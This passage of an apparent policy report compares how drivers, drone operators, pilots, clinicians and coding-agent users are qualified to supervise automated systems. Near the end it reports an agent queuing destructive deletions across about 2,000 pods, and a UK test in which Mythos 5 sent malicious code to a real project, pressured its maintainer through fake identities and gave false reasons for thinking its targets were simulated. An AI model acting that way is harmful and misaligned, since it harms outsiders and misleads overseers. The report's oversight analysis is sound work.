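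German law combines a domain credential with training on a specific system, much as EU law does for train drivers. Its engineering requirement may be excessive. A degree could help someone understand a fault report, but it doesn't show that she can judge within seconds whether a manoeuvre is safe. The requirement also shrinks the pool of people a company can hire.

California's 2018 rules for testing cars with nobody in the driving seat required less formal education. Remote operators needed the right class of driving licence. The manufacturer had to run a training programme and certify that each operator had completed enough training to do the job safely. In 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed fuller rules that treat remote drivers and remote assistants separately, which makes sense because their work is so different.

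Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts most of the responsibility on companies. On some journeys, a "user-in-charge" sits in the car, ready to take over when it signals, and must be qualified to drive. On journeys without one, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. The Act provides for checks on the operator's repute, finances and competence, but it doesn't create a personal licence for control-room staff. Another company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Much of the detail depends on later regulations, and as of 2025 the government aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

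The British approach lets a company change its training as soon as its software changes, without waiting for a licensing authority to rewrite an examination. But as with crane operators, the employer judges its own staff. The regulator can threaten the company's licence, a stronger sanction than most construction firms face, but it first has to discover that the training was poor.

### Drone pilots and drone companies

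American rules for small commercial drones began by certifying individual pilots. Under Part 107 of the FAA's regulations, the person in command needs a remote pilot certificate. She must pass a knowledge test and then complete online training every 24 months. The certificate covers drones of any make that weigh less than 55 pounds. The rules normally require the pilot or a colleague to keep the drone in sight, and a company that wants to fly farther needs a waiver or another form of approval.

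In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a different set of rules for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. The company would hold a permit for lower-risk work or a certificate for higher-risk work. It would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators to watch the flights and intervene. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate, but the company would have to train them for its own aircraft and operations.

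The proposal drops the individual certificate for drone flights beyond the operator's sight because it assumes highly automated aircraft that give the coordinator only a few simple commands. Traditional piloting skill would be of little use to her. She would need to know her company's aircraft and procedures, which company training can cover better than a national examination can. This reasoning holds only if those few commands are enough in an emergency.

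### Qualifying people for tasks

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) offers a third way to define a qualification, besides the field of work and the named system, which is by how far particular tasks are automated. It starts from the idea that designers automate particular tasks, and that "autonomous aircraft" is too broad a term to base requirements on. The degree of automation helps determine how reliable the equipment must be and what the pilot must be able to do. The framework is an initial step towards later policy and doesn't change any pilot's licence.

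It has four categories. The last column applies them to the hospital's invoice agent.

| Category | Who can do the task | Must the pilot monitor it? | Equivalent for the clerk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistive | The pilot, with help | Yes | The agent highlights unusual prices while she checks an invoice |
| Supervised | Either | Yes | The agent prepares each payment and she approves it |
| Alternative | Either, but the automation may not cope with all conditions | Not while the automation is working | The agent pays routine invoices and leaves her the rest |
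| Autonomous | Only the automation | No | The agent screens payments for fraud too fast for anyone to take over |

This gives an employer a reason for retraining that doesn't depend on version numbers. If the agent starts paying invoices overnight without approval, the payment task moves from "supervised" to "alternative". The clerk then needs new training for payments, but not for the unchanged tasks. The categories also show where skills are likely to fade. With "alternative" automation, the clerk must still be able to do the work herself but rarely practises it.

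Task categories can miss important changes, however, because a retrained model could make entirely new mistakes while each task stayed in the same category. The categories also don't account for how tasks combine. The FAA warns that the combined complexity of the automated tasks can become a significant risk, because the pilot has to predict what the whole system will do early enough to intervene.

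The FAA also acknowledges that it has no method for deciding which knowledge and skills pilots no longer need. It has decades of experience with type ratings and is trying to limit how many different qualifications pilots need. It would prefer aircraft to be similar enough for pilots to share a common core of qualifications, because variation makes training more expensive and risks negative transfer.

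An FAA-sponsored experiment suggests that automation can replace much of pilot training. In *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle*, Martos and Duerksen (2026) tested three licensed pilots and three people with no flying experience in a simulator of a remotely piloted aircraft. Both groups flew the same route with the same equipment failures. The pilots had modern avionics and simplified controls, while the beginners had a more automated system that handled failures itself and let them steer the flight path directly. The beginners flew more safely and precisely.

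The result is striking, but six people are too few to support firm conclusions. Each group used only one system, so the test doesn't show how the pilots would have done with the beginners' controls. None of the pilots had flown a remotely piloted or powered-lift aircraft before, which may have put them at a disadvantage if their old habits interfered. Because the beginners' system handled the planned failures automatically, the test provides little evidence about what would happen in a failure its designers had not foreseen.

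All three pilots also failed to calculate the aircraft's weight and balance correctly without automation, a skill that current licensing rules require. Martos and Duerksen question whether pilots still need to do this by hand. They may not if the calculator is dependable, but the Emirates crew in Melbourne entered the wrong weight into theirs and didn't notice.

### Who carries the duty

| Regime | Individual | Employer or operating company | Manufacturer or developer |
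| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No certificate | Assigns competent, trained people | Designs the system so that people can oversee it |
| NIST MAP 3.4 (voluntary) | No certificate | Defines and assesses proficiency | Can do the same for systems it builds |
| Germany, driverless cars | Technical qualification and driving licence | Keeper ensures that supervision happens | Offers training on the vehicle |
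| California, 2018 testing rules | Driving licence | Usually the manufacturer itself | Trains operators and certifies their training |
| Britain, cars with no user-in-charge | No licence under the Act | Holds the operator's licence and handles problems | Answers for how the car drives |
| US small drones, Part 107 | Remote pilot certificate | Needs FAA approval to fly beyond sight | No training duty |
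| US drones, proposed Part 108 | No pilot certificate | Holds the approval and trains staff | Declares that the aircraft meets standards |

The rules that demand most of individuals mainly require general skills, such as driving or engineering. Companies are usually responsible for knowledge of the particular machine. This division is sensible when software changes often, and it also puts the penalty on the party with more control over working conditions. A company that breaches Article 26 of the AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, while the Act sets no fine for an employee who misses an error.

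The employer often doesn't know what an update has changed, and the manufacturer doesn't know who will be on shift when it arrives. Germany requires manufacturers to offer training on the vehicle, which addresses part of this problem if they revise the course when the software changes. The AI Act relies more on the product's instructions, which a deployer may not turn into practice for its staff.

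## Clinicians and specific clinical AI tools

A hospital could use the privileges it already grants to qualify its radiologists on Transpara. Federal training rules for new kinds of mammogram and hospital privileges for robotic surgery are precedents for tying permission to equipment.

### How a hospital grants a privilege

To check a doctor's credentials, hospital staff first confirm her licence, training and work history with the bodies that issued or recorded them, and search a federal database of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. The doctor then requests privileges for a list of procedures. Her department head and a committee of colleagues compare the list with her training and recent cases, and the hospital's governing body decides.

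Hospitals usually scrutinize a doctor more closely for a period after granting her a new privilege, which the Joint Commission calls "focused professional practice evaluation". Colleagues may watch her work, review her records or compare her results with theirs. This suits surgery, where a supervisor can see most of what matters. To evaluate a radiologist who oversees an AI tool, the hospital would need to plant errors or use a set of difficult past cases.

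Clinical privileges normally specify a procedure but not the equipment used. A doctor with colonoscopy privileges can generally use any manufacturer's instrument, with or without software that highlights polyps. No hospital appears to have published a privilege for a named AI tool. Hospitals commonly require staff to finish a course before getting a login for the electronic health record, and could do the same for AI, though a login is not evidence of skill.

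### Eight hours for a new kind of mammogram

Mammography is the clearest case of equipment-specific training in American medicine. Regulations under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 require a doctor to have at least eight hours of training in a new "mammographic modality" before she reads its images independently. The rule applied to doctors who moved from film to digital images, and it also applies to tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin slices. The technologists who take the images and the physicists who check the machines have similar requirements.

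The doctor must also read at least 960 examinations every 24 months and complete 15 hours of continuing education every 36 months. If she reads too few, she must read more under direct supervision before working independently again.

The eight-hour rule covers a class of equipment, so replacing one digital system with another doesn't trigger it. The rule is also manageable because new classes appear slowly. The FDA approved the first digital mammography system in 2000 and the first tomosynthesis system in 2011. Requiring eight hours for every release of an AI tool would be a much heavier burden.

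The rule requires eight hours of training for a radiologist who learns a new modality such as tomosynthesis, but it doesn't apply to AI tools. The regulations define a modality as a technology for radiography of the breast, and Transpara scores images that another machine has taken.

Extending the rule to AI would be simple, but the eight hours only measure attendance. The regulations do require each clinic to follow up positive mammograms and review each doctor's results at least once a year. But at the rate in the Norwegian screening data, a doctor who reads the minimum of 960 examinations would see about six screen-detected cancers, and the AI would give most of them a high score. Her results are therefore weak evidence of her ability to catch AI errors.

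### Robotic surgery and the manufacturer's part in it

No federal rule sets the training a surgeon needs to operate with a robot, so each hospital writes its own criteria. A surgeon who didn't learn robotic surgery as a trainee typically takes an online course, practises on a simulator, attends a session that the manufacturer runs or sponsors, and then performs some operations while an experienced surgeon watches. Huffman and colleagues reviewed the policies of 42 US hospitals in 2021 and found that the hospitals generally required only a few supervised cases, far fewer than surgeons usually need to become proficient.

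The manufacturer knows the machine best, but it also profits when more surgeons use it. A lawsuit in Washington State showed how selling the machine can conflict with advising surgeons on its safe use. In 2008 a urologist removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot. The urologist had done two robotic operations under supervision, and this was the first without it. The manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, had advised surgeons to avoid obese patients early on, and Taylor was obese. He suffered serious complications. The New York Times reported in 2013 that internal emails from the case showed the company's sales staff pressing for easier credentialing requirements.

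The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon, because the hospital bought the robot and decided who could use it. This principle is useful for AI because a hospital can't judge who is ready to use a tool if the vendor tells only the radiologist about a new weakness, and a warning sent only to the hospital's software department may never reach the radiologist.

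The surgeon had a privilege for the robot and had completed the supervised cases his hospital required, but he still chose an unsuitable patient. Longer supervision might have helped, and so might a rule limiting his first independent cases to simple ones. A privilege can include such limits. For example, a hospital might require a second reader for a radiologist's first 200 examinations with a new AI release.

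### Whether the FDA could require training

The FDA says that it neither supervises nor accredits doctors' training on devices, and leaves that to manufacturers, doctors and hospitals. However, section 520(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the agency restrict the sale, distribution or use of a device when it cannot otherwise be reasonably sure that the device is safe and effective. The agency can limit use to "persons with specific training or experience in its use" if it determines that safe and effective use requires this.

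The section doesn't let the FDA exclude a doctor from using a device solely because she lacks certification from a recognised specialty board, or the training to be eligible for it. Congress thus allowed the FDA to consider whether a doctor is able to use a particular device, but not to reserve devices for specialists.

For the highest-risk devices, the FDA can attach such restrictions when it approves the product. In approving lasers for eye surgery, it has required the labelling to specify the training practitioners need. In 2018 it restricted Essure, a contraceptive implant, to doctors and clinics that went through a checklist with each patient.

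Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The FDA would have to issue a regulation, which can take years, to restrict one of these devices to trained users under section 520(e). That might work for a class of tools, but not for a single version of one. The FDA doesn't appear to have used the power to limit an AI device to people trained on it.

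The FDA can also make the manufacturer prove that its training works. Its rule for software that diagnoses eye disease from retinal photographs requires testing of how the training programme affects users' performance. This makes the company that changes the product responsible for the training, and the FDA doesn't have to keep track of individual doctors. The testing doesn't show that any particular doctor took the course or learned from it.

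### The surgeons' case for certificates in specific AI tools

The most direct proposal for system-specific credentials in medicine is in a white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026). The paper suggests that standard credentialing and certification programmes may be beneficial for clinicians who use specific AI tools. Hospitals would look to specialty societies for guidance on training, much as they now combine their own checks with certification by specialty boards. SAGES already develops surgical training and tests, so it has relevant experience but could also gain from such a scheme.

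Hashimoto and colleagues contrast AI with a new surgical instrument. A surgeon mainly has to adapt her hands to an instrument, but with an AI system she has to understand its limits, notice bias in its output and know when to override it. She often can't examine the reasoning of a deep learning model. They conclude that experience with such a system is less about repeated practice than about certified training in its known failure modes and appropriate uses.

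This is only half convincing, because knowing about a failure is enough to catch some errors but not others. One of the white paper's examples is a computer vision system that recognises surgical events with 98 per cent accuracy but misses bleeding behind surgical smoke. A surgeon who knows this can look for bleeding herself whenever there is smoke. Another is a language model that invents a history of irregular heartbeat while summarising a patient's records. Even if she knows that models invent things, she still can't tell which sentence is false, so she needs the habit of checking the record.

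The opacity of a clinical AI tool is also a reason to give clinicians more practice with it. The players in Bansal and colleagues' online game couldn't inspect the AI's reasoning either, and learned where it failed only by using it. A course can cover only the failures somebody has already found, and for a new release those may be few.

The second part of the argument is about consent. Hashimoto and colleagues want surgeons to tell patients about their training and experience with any AI system they will use. A certificate would make this disclosure an "objective, binary confirmation of competence". If use of the AI harmed a patient, a surgeon who had not disclosed that she lacked a certificate could be in breach of her duty to obtain informed consent, even if she had operated properly. According to the white paper, this benchmark is likely to reduce liability for surgeons and hospitals that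 meet it.

American courts disagree about whether surgeons have to disclose how experienced they are. Wisconsin's supreme court held in *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996) that a patient could use a surgeon's failure to disclose his inexperience as evidence that he had not obtained informed consent. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in *Duttry v. Patterson* (2001) that a surgeon's experience falls outside the doctrine of informed consent. A certificate would make a surgeon's experience easier to state, but wouldn't settle whether the law requires the surgeon to disclose it.

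Making certification "binary" is also a problem, because competence comes in degrees and a short test misjudges some people. Some good surgeons would have to tell patients they were uncertified, and some weaker ones could truthfully say they had passed.

Hashimoto and colleagues accept that a certified clinician can still use a tool on the wrong patient. They give the example of a doctor who takes software trained on people with Crohn's disease and uses it on someone with ulcerative colitis, a similar bowel disease. They would require developers to build guardrails that specify the clinical situations where a tool should and should not be used.

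Guardrails work well when the software can detect the situation. The white paper also describes a surgeon who applies a risk score for planned hernia repairs to an emergency trauma case. Software connected to the hospital's records could block that, because the records would show an emergency admission. The Crohn's example is harder because doctors can't at first tell which of the two diseases a patient has in roughly one in ten cases of inflammatory disease of the colon. If the record contains the wrong diagnosis, the guardrail will let the tool run.

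In aviation, equipment has certified limits and pilots have a duty to stay within them. Ong and colleagues point out that pilots may not use an automatic landing system outside its limits, such as a maximum crosswind. Pilots can check that limit because they can read the wind speed. Ong and colleagues consider it an open question whether generative AI can be made to work within equally clear boundaries.

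### A certificate with no renewal date

The white paper doesn't give the certificate an expiry date or say whether an update should trigger a new one. This is surprising because the paper discusses updates at length elsewhere. It describes the FDA's change control plans and recommends periodic audits of the AI's performance, after which a hospital might withdraw or retrain the system. It also warns that a hospital could breach its duty to provide safe equipment if it fails to apply necessary updates.

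Suppose a surgeon earns a certificate for an AI tool in January and the hospital installs a new version in March. In June she tells a patient that she is certified on the tool. That is true, but it could mislead the patient if the new version fails in different ways. But if the hospital keeps the old version until everyone has retrained, it may be liable for the delay.

The audits could solve part of this. If an audit after an update found that the tool's errors had changed, the hospital could ask certified surgeons to practise on the kinds of cases affected, and otherwise leave their certificates alone. Health care already does something similar for technical staff. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, certifies the people who configure its software and expects them to train on new versions to stay certified. But configuring the software is their main job, whereas a surgeon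 might use ten AI tools as a small part of hers.

### General skills and tool-level training

Other proposals rely more on general skills. *From Agents to Governance* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out three tiers of competence for clinicians who use large language models and agents. All clinical staff would learn the first tier, which includes checking outputs, protecting privacy and supervising an agent. They would demonstrate these skills through observable actions, such as catching an invented drug dose by comparing a draft with the patient's laboratory results, or stopping an agent that requests a patient's social history when it only needs to refill a prescription.

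The second tier covers evaluating a system's bias and reliability, and the third covers policy, updates and withdrawal. Cao and colleagues would limit these tiers to smaller groups of staff so that training doesn't overburden everyone else, and they want hospitals to provide protected time for it.

In their example of the third tier, the accuracy of an agent that writes discharge summaries falls below a threshold of 95 per cent, apparently because the hospital has changed its note template. The director of clinical informatics returns the agent from version 2.1 to version 2.0 while the technical team works on the problem. If the vendor's product doesn't allow that, staff turn the agent off and write the summaries themselves.

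A hospital needs someone who can do this, but the example also shows a weakness in reserving knowledge of updates for leaders. The doctors who sign the summaries have to notice a missing drug allergy, and they have now been through two version changes. Version 2.0 may not work with the new template either, since the template was the suspected cause. The framework has the director communicate updates, but it doesn't require the doctors to practise on the restored version.

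The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes health systems and technology companies, come closer to tool-specific training in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which CHAI (2025) announced in September. The guidance recommends training for each role and use as well as general AI literacy. It also asks hospitals to decide when staff need training on a specific tool before it is introduced, and whether some tools need regular training.

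Hospitals should also arrange for vendors to tell them about updates that might call for an unplanned check of the tool's performance. Joint Commission and CHAI set no pass mark for the people who use the tool, and the voluntary certification they plan would be for responsible use by health care organisations. A hospital could still use the vendor's notice to decide whether its radiologists need a short test.

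The legal scholars Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a 2026 commentary, that the guidance is not yet a condition of accreditation. They expect it to influence lawsuits anyway, because courts can use guidance from reputable bodies to decide what counts as reasonable care. A doctor could argue that her hospital should have trained her. Many hospitals are still far from meeting the guidance. The commentary cites research in which 61 per cent of hospitals that used AI had checked its accuracy on their own patients, and 44 per cent had checked it for bias.

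AHRQ, the US government's health care research agency, recommends teaching clinicians each tool's known limits, when to question it and how to intervene. But it acknowledges that clinicians may get a new tool with minimal explanation and have to work out how to use it responsibly.

In a 2022 report, Health Education England and the NHS AI Lab recommended foundational AI education for all health workers, further education according to their role, and product-specific training for those who use a particular tool. This division is sensible because a nurse who moves hospitals keeps what she knows about automation bias, and the new hospital only has to teach her its own software. The report did not create a product-specific certificate or a schedule for renewing one.

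Ong and colleagues also draw on aviation, and they consider what doctors learn before using AI. They suggest restricting trainees' access to AI tools in clinical care until they have basic clinical skills, because a doctor who learned with AI from the start may never acquire the skills to check it. This would make the domain credential a condition of using the tool. They also borrow the rule that pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing should reduce it step by step, or disconnect it, until they do. A doctor can follow that rule only if she can still do the work without the AI and knows how to turn it off.

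### Licensing the AI instead

Other proposals would license the software. Eric Bressman and colleagues argued in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025 that generative AI has too many uses for the FDA's usual device process, which works best for a product with one manufacturer and a narrow task. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* summarises their plan, which borrows from the licensing of doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The last column of this table adds what each step would still require of the clinician.

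| Step | Doctor | Proposed equivalent for AI | What the clinician would still need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | Degree, examinations and supervised training | Technical tests and a supervised pilot | The ability to judge the AI's work in the pilot |
| Scope | Services, patients and degree of independence | Functions, patients and degree of autonomy | Knowledge of where the AI's scope ends |
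| Local permission | Privileges at a hospital | Privileges that the hospital can revoke | Notice when those privileges change |
| Continued checks | Education and periodic assessment | Yearly benchmark tests and clinical results | Practice if the AI's errors change |

Bergman, in an interview with Penn LDI, describes licensing an AI for a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination. It would then work under supervision before receiving a licence for a defined set of tasks, renewable every one or two years. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports on a similar idea in an FDA discussion paper, which proposed testing generative AI devices like medical students and comparing them with average clinicians.

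The main attraction of licensing the AI itself is that thousands of hospitals wouldn't each have to test the same product, just as they don't each examine every doctor from scratch. Palmieri and colleagues make this comparison and note that no such licensing agency exists for AI. But a licence for the AI doesn't show that the person supervising it is competent. Under Bressman's plan, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for higher-risk functions, while more of the liability would pass to developers when the AI worked with greater autonomy on lower-risk ones. The clinician's ability to catch errors would therefore matter most for the higher-risk functions.

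In many US states, a physician assistant works under a written agreement with a particular doctor, who learns that person's strengths and weaknesses over time. A new AI model, by contrast, can replace the old one overnight under the same licence, and the doctor couldn't tell from a yearly benchmark test what had changed.

An editorial in the same journal, reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, called the proposal a "clever thought experiment". It welcomed the flexibility but identified two obstacles: deciding who is responsible and making sure regulators have enough expertise.

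The Cicero Institute, a policy group, proposes a much bolder plan in its model bill for US states, the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). The bill is based on the view that people will use medical AI whatever the law says, and that shortages of doctors already harm patients. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), by Azra Bihorac, describes version 2.1, under which a state would license a company to provide clinical services through AI, sometimes without a person supervising each case. If the state took longer than 90 days to decide, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa.

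Doctors are in short supply, and requiring a specially certified supervisor for every tool could make the shortage worse. But automatic approval would weaken the main safeguard that could justify less supervision. The NRC lets some new reactors operate without individually licensed staff only after finding that their safety doesn't depend on human action.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, has opposed treating AI as a practitioner. A proposal within the organisation, *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". In November the association announced a policy titled *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*, and AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguishes AI that supports health care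 from the practice of medicine. The AMA represents people whose work AI might replace, but the dispute isn't only about protecting jobs. Utah's medical licensing board called for the suspension of a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions, according to a letter from 11 organisations that Public Citizen published in July 2026.

The AMA accepts a form of authorisation for AI. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that the AMA's October framework would require evidence before an agent takes on clinical functions, and continued good performance afterwards. The framework's questions include what an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable. It uses the word "licensure", but a footnote that Nonalgorithmic quotes defines this as permission to operate "in a defined clinical capacity", as distinct from a licence to practise medicine.

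A separate AMA brief on liability, also from October, is more directly relevant to the people who supervise AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, responsibility should depend on each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Doctors would be responsible for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise. By that standard, a hospital that installed a new version without telling anyone would have a weak case against the radiologist who missed the first error it introduced.

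## Supervisors of AI agents and security tools

Doctors who supervise AI tools hold a medical licence, but software engineers who supervise AI coding agents usually need no licence, and their employers may never have asked them to oversee anything. Many people who direct agents became overseers by installing the software. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight has to be deliberate, which means that an organisation names and trains its overseers.

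### One person and many agents

Some of the best public data on supervising AI agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The user describes what she wants, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or needs her input. She decides which actions it may take without asking, reviews its plans, interrupts it when it goes wrong and checks the result.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each prompt led on average to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. The supervisor is therefore responsible for many choices that she didn't make and may not have noticed.

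The agent can also influence the decisions the supervisor does make. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But a record that a person made the final choice is weak evidence that she exercised independent judgement.

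Supervision is harder to observe when one person runs many agents. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes a manager agent that delegates work to helpers, checks their output and passes on only the decisions that a person must make. Some people may be running hundreds or thousands of agents this way. The supervisor depends on the manager agent to flag what needs her attention. An examiner who planted errors only among the decisions that reached her would not test an important part of her job, deciding what the manager agent may settle without her.

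### Approving commands one at a time

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, unless the user had changed the settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式*, a Chinese news report. But users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they may read a plan more carefully than a request to run one command.

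A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research supplier recruit 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command. They also gave the same commands to an automated check. The published totals imply these results:

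| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89 per cent. Using both would have raised the total to only 89.6 per cent. The testers' catch rate also fell during the session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after more than 50 requests.

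Anthropic sells the product and benefits if it interrupts people less, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Even so, the result weakens the case for a credential based on knowledge. The commands were obviously dangerous, so the testers probably needed to pay more attention rather than know more about the model, and a certificate wouldn't have done much to keep them attentive at the fifty-first request.

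On August 14, Anthropic made the automated check the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The job of a user who accepted the new default changed from approving each step to finding out afterwards what had gone wrong.

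Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to end processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. A human reviewer would mainly have needed to know what was running on those machines to catch the problem, so for this task it makes sense to test reviewers on their employer's systems as well as on the agent.

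### Why experience is not proof of competence

Supervisors give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By their 750th session, users did so more than 40 per cent of the time, Blockchain News reported, but they interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of exchanges compared with 5 per cent for new users.

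Some of the increase may come from the change of method rather than from veterans getting better at judging when to step in. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a request, while one who lets it run has to interrupt. According to the study's text, reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), part of the shift may reflect users adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences. The comparison also predates the August change. Since then, new users on most plans have started with far fewer requests to approve.

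These figures don't show whether the interruptions were right. A user may interrupt because she spotted a dangerous command or because she changed her mind about the colour of a button. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

A clean record is also weak evidence. At four exchanges per session and ten actions per exchange, 750 sessions involve about 30,000 actions. If one action in 100,000 were seriously harmful, about three-quarters of users would never have encountered one. A user who approved every action without reading it would have the same record as a careful user, and both would probably have used several versions of the model during those sessions.

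Knowledge of the task seems to matter more than time with the tool. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, a model rated each user's expertise in the task. An accountant who had never used the programming language Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users with intermediate expertise or better. People in software jobs did only slightly better than everyone else.

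This supports domain credentials over system-specific ones, but not conclusively. The model's ratings of expertise were based partly on whether users caught Claude's errors, so they already reflected some skill at oversight. The study also measured whether users got what they wanted, but a script can pass every test and still send customers' data to the wrong place.

### What certificates test

AI developers mostly certify people to use their products or build with them. Anthropic offers free courses that end in a certificate of completion, and in March 2026 it introduced an exam, the Claude Certified Architect, for people who design applications around Claude. In September 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. No widely available certificate appears to test whether a person can catch a particular agent's mistakes.

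| Certificate | What the examination covers | How long it lasts | Product or version named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Cloud Generative AI Leader | Business uses of generative AI | Three years | Google's products, no model version |
| NVIDIA Agentic AI Professional | Building and running agents | Two years | NVIDIA's tools, no model version |
| IAPP AI Governance Professional | AI law, risk and governance | Two years, with continuing education | Neither |
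| CompTIA Security+ | General cybersecurity | Three years | Neither |
| Microsoft Security Operations Analyst | Investigating threats with Microsoft's security tools | One year | Products, no version |
| Red Hat Certified System Administrator | Practical tasks on a working system | Three years | Product and release |

Microsoft's certificate comes closest to recertification after updates. Holders renew it each year by passing a free online test that concentrates on recent changes to the products. They take the test unsupervised and can look things up, so it's a good way to make them read about the changes but poor evidence that they can handle them. Red Hat tests practical skill on a named release of its Linux operating system. It can do this because it supports each major release for about ten years, far longer than AI developers keep most models available.

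In cybersecurity, a general qualification keeps its value when an employer changes tools. A vendor's qualification is better evidence that an analyst can use that vendor's product, but it also gives the employer a reason to stay with the vendor.

Under a manual the US Defense Department issued in 2023, people in cyber roles first need a foundational qualification, which they can get through education, training or a certificate such as Security+. They then have to show on the job that they can do the work, and their part of the department can add requirements for its own systems. They also need at least 20 hours of professional development a year.

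The department's earlier rules were narrower and required many technical staff to hold a certificate for the operating system or security tools they worked on. The newer arrangement is closer to the American crane rule. It would suit AI security tools well if someone repeats the local check after each important update.

### Access programmes for cyber and biology models

AI companies restrict access to their most powerful models for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations can apply to Anthropic for Claude Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable. OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can request access for a team, and researchers can apply separately for a more permissive model.

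Both companies describe these programmes in terms of who the applicants are and what they intend to do, and neither mentions testing how well an analyst can supervise the model. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep out criminals, since a skilled attacker would pass such a test. But an approved company could give its access to a newly hired analyst. The developer could close this gap by asking each approved company to name its supervisors and show how they performed on seeded errors.

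Restricting access also works only while outsiders can't build an equivalent. In October 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study that tested whether coding agents can re-create biological AI tools from limited information and considered what that means for managed access.

### What the UK test supervisors needed to know

AISI would pass any reasonable check of identity and purpose. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

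Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports these actions in 9 of the model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The supervisors were experts in testing AI, so a general course would have taught them little. They didn't know how this model would behave when given a very hard task and open internet access. AISI had judged the risk of that combination acceptable for earlier models, and it acknowledges that it didn't revisit this quickly enough as models improved. Its staff also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Until then, it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave as intended needed such an instruction.

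The supervisors would also have needed to know how unreliable the model's explanations were. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often stated that its targets were simulated, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the project's maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers keep such files too.

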